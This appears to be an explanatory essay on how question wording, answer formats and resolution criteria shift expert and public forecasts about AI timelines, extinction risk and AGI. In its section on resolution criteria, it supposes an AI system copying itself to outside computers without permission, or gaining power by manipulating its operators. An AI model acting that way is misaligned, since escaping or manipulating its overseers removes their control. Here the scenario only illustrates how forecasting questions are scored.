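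Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgment. The paper's preferred analysis pools the two questions into a single forecast for automating "all tasks or occupations", which reaches 50% in 2073. A post publicising this work was titled *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, which is fair criticism of anyone who quotes only 2047. But neither group of respondents gave 2073 as its answer, and the pooled date depends on how much weight the analyst gives each wording.

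The 2024 results had not yet come out in July 2025, when Grace replied to AlexChalk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey.

### Extinction and loss of control

The 2023 survey's questions about extinction come closer to a proper wording experiment. Each respondent received one of three versions at random, two of which differed only in the cause they named. The version behind the 5% figure named "future AI advances", and the other named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

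| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The second event is part of the first. If people can't control an advanced AI system and humanity dies out as a result, then advances in AI have caused human extinction. The broader question also covers disasters in which the AI does exactly what its users want, such as helping a terrorist group to engineer a virus. Writing A for a catastrophe caused by AI advances and C for one caused by loss of control:

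P(A) = P(C) + P(A but not C)

The last term can't be negative, so P(C) can't be greater than P(A). It should probably be smaller, because respondents took the other dangers seriously. In a separate part of the survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The answers were nevertheless in the wrong order. The difference between the means is 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had the same reversal, with means of 15.7% and 20.5% and medians of 5% and 10%. Each group had only about 150 people, though, so that result would be weak evidence on its own.

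The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was slightly under half with the first wording and slightly over half with the second, so a difference of about four percentage points in that share moved the median from 5% to 10%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for such reversals in 1994, which they called support theory. Their central idea is that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event behind it. A description brings certain possibilities and reasons to mind, and these give it a level of support, s. The judged probability of description A, when the alternative is B, is:

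P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Now suppose that A is a general description and that "C or D" covers exactly the same cases in more detail. According to the theory:

s(A) ≤ s(C) + s(D)

Spelling out the details of an event can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those possibilities more vivid. Tversky and Koehler found, for example, that people gave death from natural causes a lower probability than the total they gave to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Under their inequality, a general description can have no more support than its parts combined, but it can have less support than a single part, so loss of control can seem more likely than the wider category that contains it.

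The same person, with the same knowledge, could give three different answers depending on how the event is worded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the absence of any AI catastrophe has a support of 90. "Future AI advances" is abstract and brings little to mind, so it has a support of 10 and a judged probability of 10 / 100 = 10%. "Human inability to control" AI suggests a particular story and has a support of 15, which gives 15 / 105, or about 14%. If a third question named both loss of control and deliberate misuse, and misuse added another 10, the answer would be 25 / 115, or about 22%.

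A question writer can use the same mechanism to push estimates down by spelling out ways things might go well. A suggestive example comes from the 2023 survey, in which nearly all respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the last. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". This was despite the five-part question telling people to assume that HLMI would exist, which might be expected to raise the figure. Naming four less terrible outcomes probably lowered the estimate for the worst one somewhat. But the answer format also changed, so this comparison isolates the effect of wording less well than the one between the two causes.

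Support theory is one possible explanation for the reversal, and misreading is another. Some respondents may have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and estimated how likely it was to cause extinction. The chance of extinction if humans lose control can be much higher than the chance that both happen, so their answers would have been logical. A future survey could test this by asking for "the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI and that this causes extinction". If the answer dropped below the one for "future AI advances", misreading would be the better explanation.

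### What agreement across the wordings shows

Grace and colleagues place more weight on how similar the answers were. Besides the two versions above, they asked a third with a 100-year limit and the five-part question about HLMI. The medians for the four questions were 5%, 10%, 5% and 5%. On each, a majority of respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more. They call the similarity of answers across questions, surveys and groups of respondents "robust evidence" that most AI researchers thought the risk was nontrivial.

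Most respondents gave at least 5% under every wording in the survey, so one loaded phrase can't explain that result. The choice of which wording to quote does affect more precise claims, such as that the typical researcher puts the risk at 10%, or that researchers fear loss of control more than AI in general.

The same team wrote all four questions, and all four mention human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that researchers criticised this framing for encouraging the idea of an existential threat. They also objected to the instruction to assume HLMI, but only the five-part question included it, and answers to the other three were no lower. The objection to the framing is harder to dismiss. Respondents could type 0%, but being asked for a probability of extinction may suggest that the organisers consider it a serious possibility. All four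 versions would have this effect, so comparing them can't reveal it.

Surveys by other teams give some idea of how far the result extends. A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and only 36% agreed. "Plausible" is vague, and someone who puts the risk at 5% might reasonably answer either way. The difference may come from that word, from the mention of decisions made by AI, or from the respondents. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers used almost the same wording as the five-part question, and the median for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI was 2%. The gap between the medians from these two similar questions is more likely to reflect who answered and when.

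For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. They included an open question about worries, which didn't suggest any particular danger, partly because they shared the objection to asking directly about extinction. The answers don't show what probability researchers give to a danger they didn't mention, since someone could write about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

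### Different definitions of AGI

Another problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that forecasters often use the same name for different events. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members about an AI system that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

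A footnote in the institute's article defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile used in the main definition. But the footnote sets no limit on cost, and "the vast majority" of tasks across the economy could leave out a few occupations completely, while the main definition requires 90% of the tasks in each one. It isn't clear which event would come first. A reader who relied on the footnote could describe the 2050 forecast incorrectly.

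Metaculus uses different definitions. Its main question about general AI requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a human, and to do well on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car when given a suitable robot body. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Neither question requires the system to be cheap or able to replace anyone at work. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

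Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work that people typically can. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2028 and provisionally put the probability at 65%.

| Event | Standard | Physical work | Cost limit | Forecast |
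|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | 50% by 2047 (2023 survey) |
| The panel's AGI | 90th-percentile professionals, 90% of tasks in each occupation | Excluded | Five times human cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus's general AI | Four specified tests | One assembly task | None | Median of 2031 (in 2025) |
| Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Excluded | None | 65% before 2028 |

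Legg's forecast and the expert panel's are more than two decades apart, and some of that gap must come from their different definitions. A machine could match a typical person's thinking long before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers, engineers and accountants at an acceptable price. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect the first in 2027 and the second much later. But putting more than twenty years between them would require an unusual view of AI progress, so there is probably a real disagreement as well.

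Sometimes a difference in definitions can't explain why two groups' forecasts differ. If event A can't happen without event B, a consistent forecaster won't date A before B. So if the group forecasting A gives the earlier date, A's stricter definition can't be the reason. HLMI and the panel's AGI nearly fit this pattern. HLMI includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It looks like the harder target, yet the AI Impacts respondents expected it by 2047, while the panel expected its apparently easier version in 2050. The panel's date also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so an ordinary median would be even later.

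The comparison is imperfect because "better than human workers" could mean better than average ones, which would make the panel's 90th-percentile standard higher in that respect. Panel members were also forecasting when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI existed, and agreement may take a few years. Even so, the different definitions probably make the disagreement between these two groups look smaller than it is.

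Differences in belief are easier to isolate when everyone answers the same question. On the panel's definition of AGI, superforecasters gave a median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. The institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Wording can't account for those differences. If the criteria stayed the same, it can't explain the change in Metaculus's forecast between 2023 and 2025 either, although different people may have been forecasting by then.

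Grace and colleagues mention that people also commonly confuse AGI with "transformative" AI. An AI system could transform the economy without being general, so forecasters who agree about everything else can give different dates if one is asked about AGI and the other about transformative AI. An experiment that varies the wording within one panel could measure how much the definitions affect the answers.

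### Polls on whether AI is moving too fast

The same difficulty affects questions about what should happen next. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five US polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. The highest and lowest figures come from two polls taken about a week apart in September. CBS News and YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% chose slowing down or stopping. Quinnipiac University offered similar choices but specified that companies would slow down or stop developing "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". In that poll, 77% chose slowing down or stopping, and 30% chose stopping, compared with 12% in the CBS News and YouGov poll.

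The added phrase makes a pause sound temporary and gives a reason for it, so it may well have raised the total. But different pollsters interviewed different people, and nobody randomly assigned the wordings. In the other three polls, 59%, 64% and 71% said AI was moving too quickly. The 59% comes from a Fox News poll in January, eight months before the other four began, and the polls also differed in whether they covered all adults or only registered voters. The 22-point range across the five polls therefore doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. All five found a majority on the same side, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

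AI researchers may hold similar views. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This result combines two different policies. In the CBS poll, people who wanted to slow down outnumbered those who wanted to stop by more than three to one, while in the Quinnipiac poll the ratio was about three to two. The majority among researchers could therefore consist mostly of people who want a modest delay, or include a large group who want development to end. The result would also mean something different if the question had offered a pause only until safety tests were complete.

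## How the answer format changes the number

Two people who agree on what an event is and how likely it is can still give different forecasts if they have to answer in different formats. Organisers decide whether to ask for a date or a probability, whether to use percentages or odds, and whether to leave the answer open or offer a list. In one survey of the public, switching from percentages to odds and adding a few examples lowered the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. News reports seldom mention these choices.

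### Dates or probabilities

Anyone who forecasts HLMI has at least a rough probability in mind for each future year. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues asked for these probabilities in two ways. The fixed-years group gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent forecaster should describe the same curve either way. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance within 20 years should also answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the probability to reach 50%.

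The team randomly assigned each person to one of the two versions for the whole survey. Both versions defined HLMI the same way, but the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years group after 34 (2057). Fixed years had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Neither date appeared in the headlines, because the researchers combined the two groups. They first fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This is a flexible curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%:

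F(t) = [1 / Γ(k)] × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. The number k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers to match three answers, it usually misses some of them slightly.

When k equals 1, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 18% within 20 and 40% within 50. A curve with k = 1 and θ = 98 fits these answers closely and reaches 50% after 68 years. The respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years, and may think there is a good chance that HLMI will never arrive. The curve cannot represent that opinion, because it always approaches 100% over time.

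The researchers then averaged everyone's curves, giving the two versions equal weight. The averaged curve reached 50% after 24 years, which is the source of the widely quoted 2047 date. As a simplified example, if each group's answers followed a k = 1 curve, with midpoints at 17 and 34 years, the average of the two curves would reach 50% after 23.6 years. The fixed-probabilities group would then be at 62% and the fixed-years group at 38%. The real curves have different shapes, but the 50% for 2047 also averages the answers of a group that thought HLMI more likely than not by then and a group that thought it less likely than not.

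Combining the versions is reasonable, since Grace and colleagues say they don't know which is more accurate, and it doesn't distort comparisons between rounds that used the same mixture. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022, so the format can't explain why researchers' forecasts moved earlier. But comparing 2047 with a survey that used only one version can mislead, because the 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between 2022 and 2023.

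Part of the gap may come from the numbers printed in the question. A respondent who sees "50 years" may take it as a hint that such a long wait is plausible. In the fixed-probabilities version, someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that HLMI will never arrive also can't truthfully name a year by which it will be 90% likely. If they name one anyway, the fitted curve will place HLMI too early.

A survey on another subject used the same two formats and got a different result. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. After fitting curves to the answers, they found no significant difference between the formats in respondents' median forecasts (p = 0.882).

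| Format | AI researchers' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date: chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Fixed date: chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probability: year of 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Fixed probability: year of 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Fixed probability: year of 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The raw answers still differ in the long run. Researchers given a fixed date put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those given a fixed probability put it at 90% by then. In the near term, the fixed-probability group's forecast was slightly lower. A straight line between its 10% and 50% answers gives about 18% for 2034, compared with the fixed-date group's 25%. A test that compares the middle of the forecasts can miss differences at both ends.

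Dreksler and colleagues warn that the fixed-probability group couldn't answer "never", which may have made the group's dates too early. Many respondents would have wanted that option. When the survey asked separately for the chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience, researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 29%. Anyone who answered more than 10% could not truthfully name a year by which such systems would have a 90% chance of existing.

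In a study of forecasts that could be scored, fixed probabilities were much better than fixed ranges for identifying people who consistently forecast well. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, participants spread 100% over fixed ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values that matched fixed probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The correlation between participants' accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.26 with fixed ranges and 0.58 with fixed probabilities.

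That is useful to anyone recruiting forecasters, but it doesn't show that the typical fixed-probabilities date for HLMI is closer to the truth, since a whole group can be consistently too early. Some participants also gave answers that made no sense, such as a lower value for the 75% point than for the 50% point. People who find the format confusing when forecasting exchange rates probably won't find it easier when forecasting machine intelligence.

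### Percentages or odds

In a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, two ways of asking about the chance of human extinction by 2100 produced medians that differed by a factor of 750,000. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing the probabilities of some other events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) reports both medians in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

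One of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median answer in odds put human extinction at 50 times less likely than being killed by lightning, while the median percentage put it at 15,000 times more likely. These two answers are hard to see as measurements of the same belief. Many respondents probably had no number in mind beforehand and used the format to work out what a sensible answer would look like.

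Percentages and odds suggest different numbers to respondents. Percentages suggest whole numbers from 0 to 100, so people who want to say "very unlikely, but possible" may settle on 1% or 5%. Odds have no obvious upper limit, and people often see them used for lotteries and freak accidents, so the same person might write "1 in a million", which is 10,000 times smaller than 1%. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader said that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low, whereas 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal.

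The examples may have mattered more than the odds format. Lightning deaths and similar events show respondents what a small probability looks like, but they also suggest that the answer should be similarly small. Because the organisers changed the examples and the format together, we can't tell from the two medians how much each contributed. Another reader of the announcement proposed a follow-up to help separate the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as the 0.00001% chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Another would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the first group gave tiny numbers and the second gave large ones, the examples would be the main cause.

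An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This seems likely, but as a critic replied, the effect could shrink a thousandfold among superforecasters and still change their estimates by a factor of about 1,000.

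In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who answered "5%" in the Expert Survey also meant something far smaller. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers were confused attempts to express a minuscule chance. Grace knows of only one study that has found such an extreme effect, and she adds that the smaller numbers might not be more reliable. The respondents who had thought most about the subject did not give lower estimates, although they had had more time to compare the risk with other unlikely events.

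The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. The public's median was also 5% when people answered in percentages, but a different format produced a median of 1 in 15 million, so people can evidently answer 5% without firmly believing anything close to it. The argument about people who had thought more about AI is better, but some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

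The answer format could also change the median greatly by affecting only the less worried researchers. In the version of the question behind the 5% figure, 47% of researchers gave at least 10% and 53% gave less. Suppose that asking for odds would have led everyone in the second group to give a tiny number and had no effect on the first group. The median would fall from 5% to almost nothing. The mean, which was 16.2%, would stay above 10%, because the answers below 10% contributed at most 5.3 points to it. This would overturn the best-known result, the 5% median, but would not show that researchers in general dismiss the risk. Only a version of the survey that asks some researchers for odds could show whether this happens.

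In September 2023 the institute listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among its research priorities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written with the institute, explains that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. The planned work would test whether top forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. Another idea was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning. Forecasters would not have to invent a number, but the lightning risk could again anchor their answers. In a comment, Stan Pinsent suggested that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in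 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

The scale on which people enter a forecast may change their answers. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) compares forecasts made on a natural scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, with forecasts made on a logarithmic scale, where they stand for equal multiples. As the date for settling the questions approached, natural-scale forecasts tended to gather around a single value, while logarithmic forecasts kept giving some probability to near-impossible outcomes. The scale itself is the most likely explanation, according to the paper. The logarithmic forecasts still scored better than three computational models, so a format can produce good scores even if the probability distribution it records isn't quite what the forecaster meant.

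### Listed options and equal shares

A list of possible outcomes gives respondents another hint. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when people assign probabilities to listed events, their answers are biased towards equal shares, such as 50% each for two events or 25% each for four. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. This bias is called partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the organiser divides up the possibilities.

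A simple formula describes the bias:

p = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

Here p is the probability someone states, n is the number of options, and b is the probability they would give if the list had no influence. The weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the list, to 1, for someone who gives every option the same probability. The formula follows a model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008), which combines a person's support for an event with a prior belief that all the options are equally likely.

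A question's wording can suggest a list of possibilities without printing one. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven. Someone with no weather forecast should answer 1/7, or about 14%, to both. But if w is 0.3, the first wording produces an answer of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14.3% = 25%, and the second produces 14%.

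*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers one explanation for the bias and for why it should fade with knowledge. It models people as judging probabilities from a limited number of imagined cases. In a simple version, suppose someone imagines N cases and the event happens in k of them. If they start as though they had already seen one case of each of the n options, their estimate is (k + 1) / (N + n). This is the same formula, with b = k/N and w = n / (N + n). With three options, w is 0.3 for someone who imagines seven cases and 0.03 for someone who can draw on 97.

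Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. Betting doesn't remove the bias either. The Journalist's Resource summarises market experiments in which traders' probabilities for the separate parts of a range added up to more than the probability for the whole range as a single item. The median difference was 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for the football World Cup.

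*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans recruited online. It confirmed most of the original results, including the effect on estimates of a job applicant's chances after reading part of a reference letter, but the effects were weaker. It found no consistent support for the effect in one of the probability questions or in an experiment where people chose between bets. It would therefore be unwise to assume a large w for AI experts based on the older studies.

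Partition dependence may help explain why, in the Expert Survey, the mean was 16.2% for the question about "future AI advances" but 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome in the five-part question. The first question has two possible outcomes, so equal shares would be 50% each. The second has five, so they would be 20% each. If both questions concerned the same event, a w of 0.24 and an underlying belief of 5.5% would reproduce both means. This doesn't test the theory, because two unknown numbers can usually be made to fit two results, and the questions also differed in wording and assumptions. But it shows that a fairly small bias towards equal shares could produce a large gap.

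### The expert panel's three scenarios for 2030

In its first wave, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked members to divide 100% among three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each percentage was a forecast of the share of the panel that would choose that scenario as the best match. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report averages of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. They used averages because medians might not have added up to 100%.

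In the rapid scenario, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and find new cures for cancer. Even in the slow one, it could do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours, write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. AI would still rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. All three scenarios described what AI could do reliably and at a reasonable cost, whether or not anyone used it that way.

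Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario, the least ambitious option, assumed a great deal of progress, and described it as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents could not choose stagnation, or modest improvements that fell well short of that scenario. Bouchard worried that they would take the three scenarios as a guide to the plausible range and raise their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues instead saw the slow scenario as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels".

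One of the paper's authors replied that the words "best matching" made up for the missing option, because the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three if AI stagnated, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author also said that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities, that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range. But the author agreed that the published results should have included that wording and promised to add it.

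The reply resolves the logical problem with the question, because someone who expects stagnation can answer truthfully by putting their probability on "slow". It doesn't remove partition dependence, because stagnation and slow progress then share a single option. Suppose a panel member's real beliefs are those in the second column below, and w is 0.3.

| Scenario | Belief | Answer with three options | Answer with four options |
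|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 20% | Included in slow | 21.5% |
| Slow | 30% | 45% (includes stagnation) | 28.5% |
| Moderate | 35% | 34.5% | 32% |
| Rapid | 15% | 20.5% | 18% |

With three options, the answer for slow progress or less is 0.3 × 33.3% + 0.7 × 50% = 45%. With four, stagnation gets 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 20% = 21.5% and slow gets 28.5%, for a total of 50%. Listing stagnation separately therefore raises the answer for slow progress or less by five points and lowers each of the other scenarios by 2.5 points. Splitting "rapid" in two instead would shift the answers toward faster progress.

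The formula also limits how much this bias could have distorted the result. Adding a fourth option, stagnation, lowers the answer for rapid progress by w/12. The panel's average for rapid was 23%, and since the underlying belief can't be negative, w can't be more than 0.69 if it is the same for everyone. The average could therefore have fallen by at most 5.75 points, to just over 17%. By the same reasoning, the share for slow progress or less could have risen from 28% to at most 39.5%. This bias alone is too small for a stagnation option to have made most experts expect slow progress.

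Bouchard's main concern was anchoring, which the formula doesn't limit. Calling a scenario "slow" may persuade people that such progress is the least they should expect, and so change b. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute that year, doubted that this had happened. He argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had thought it very ambitious. Bouchard answered that someone could equally have used a high percentage as evidence that the framing hadn't influenced respondents. Bouchard's argument is stronger. The low figure suggests that few panel members found the slow scenario extremely ambitious, but they had read all three scenarios before they answered, and only asking a second version of the question could show how they would have answered without those options. Tereick later agreed that the question could have included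 an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios.

People also disagreed about how far the slow scenario was from the AI of 2025. Some panel members thought AI had already reached it. The institute had tested a version of the survey with a section on current capabilities. That section could have separated disagreements about the present from disagreements about the future, but it would have made the survey longer.

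By December 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and with it two other central conjectures of analysis. AI had thus met the slow scenario's standard for coding and exceeded its standard for difficult problems. The standard for household robots is harder to meet. In December 2025, Bouchard pointed out that the Metaculus forecast for robots able to do such chores was mid-2032. These developments don't settle the argument about the answer options, because the panel needed to be able to express its full range of opinion when it answered, and a missing option can distort the answers even if the outcome it describes never happens.

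### Numbers in the background material

What respondents read before answering can also anchor their forecasts. One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, later suspected that the background material had kept other people's forecasts down. It included an estimate of 10% by the philosopher Toby Ord and a similar one by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The participant thought that many forecasters had taken these as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to seem even more extreme.

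This is an anecdote, and the same numbers could have had the opposite effect on other people. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, according to figures a reader posted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. For someone starting that low, seeing 10% is more likely to raise an estimate than to cap it. Ord's figure also covered existential risk, a broader category than extinction, so it didn't directly address the question participants were answering.

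LEAP provides a better-documented case of a number that could have influenced forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues asked the panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, they said the current figure was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a study whose later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline.

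The median expert forecast was 18%, which is nine times the baseline the experts saw and a little more than four times the revised one. If the experts multiplied the baseline by nine, the revised baseline would have led them to forecast about 37%. If they instead pictured how people would work in 2030, the revised baseline might not have changed their forecasts. Giving each baseline to half the panel would show how much it affects the forecasts.

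## How resolution criteria change what is being forecast

"AI escapes human control" is too vague to score as a forecast, because people who watched the same events could disagree about whether humans had lost control. To turn the concern into a forecasting question, organisers must write resolution criteria and choose a judge to apply them. Forecasters then estimate the chance that the judge will answer yes, which may differ from the chance that the concern comes true.

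Suppose a question about losing control of AI resolves yes if, by the end of 2030, a company or government confirms that an AI system copied itself onto outside computers and ran there for 30 days without permission. A faulty script that copied a harmless model onto a forgotten server would satisfy this rule, although nobody would have lost control of anything that mattered. The question would resolve no if a company hid a real escape, or if an AI system gained power by manipulating its operators without leaving its own computers, even though people would have lost control of an AI system in both cases.

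Write p for the probability that the concern comes true, h for the chance of a yes if it does, and f for the chance of a yes if it doesn't:

P(yes) = p × h + (1 − p) × f

A forecaster might think there is a 2% chance of an escape. They might also expect the resolution rule to catch 80% of real escapes and to produce a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no escape. Their forecast that the question will resolve yes should be 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%. If the organisers then require confirmation from three independent investigators, the detection rate might fall to 30% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, which would lower the forecast to 0.7%. Reading these forecasts as the forecaster's probability of an escape would overstate it by a factor of about three in the first case and understate it by about the same factor in the second.

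The two errors cancel out when p equals f / (1 − h + f). Under the looser rule, this happens at 20%, so the rule exaggerates any danger the forecaster thinks is less likely than that. For most people who have answered surveys, this would include extinction. Under the stricter rule, the errors cancel out at 0.14%, so almost every estimate comes out too low.

### Nick Bostrom as the judge of AGI

A question's resolution can depend on the judgment of one named person. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The medians for all experts were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

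Bostrom can consider everything a system does, so a company couldn't win his affirmation by training a model for a few known tests. But forecasters have to predict his judgment as well as AI progress. He might demand more than most people do, or raise his standard as AI improves. He must also still be available to judge. More than 54 percentage points of the superforecasters' 74.8% fall after 2050, when Bostrom will be at least 77. They were probably thinking about whether AGI would exist and paying little attention to whether he would be there to affirm it, unless they expected him to live a very long time or have a stand-in.

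The tournament and a follow-up survey of its participants also used other rules for something like AGI.

| Rule | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| One system passes four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and an old video game | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
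| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World GDP in one year beats its previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

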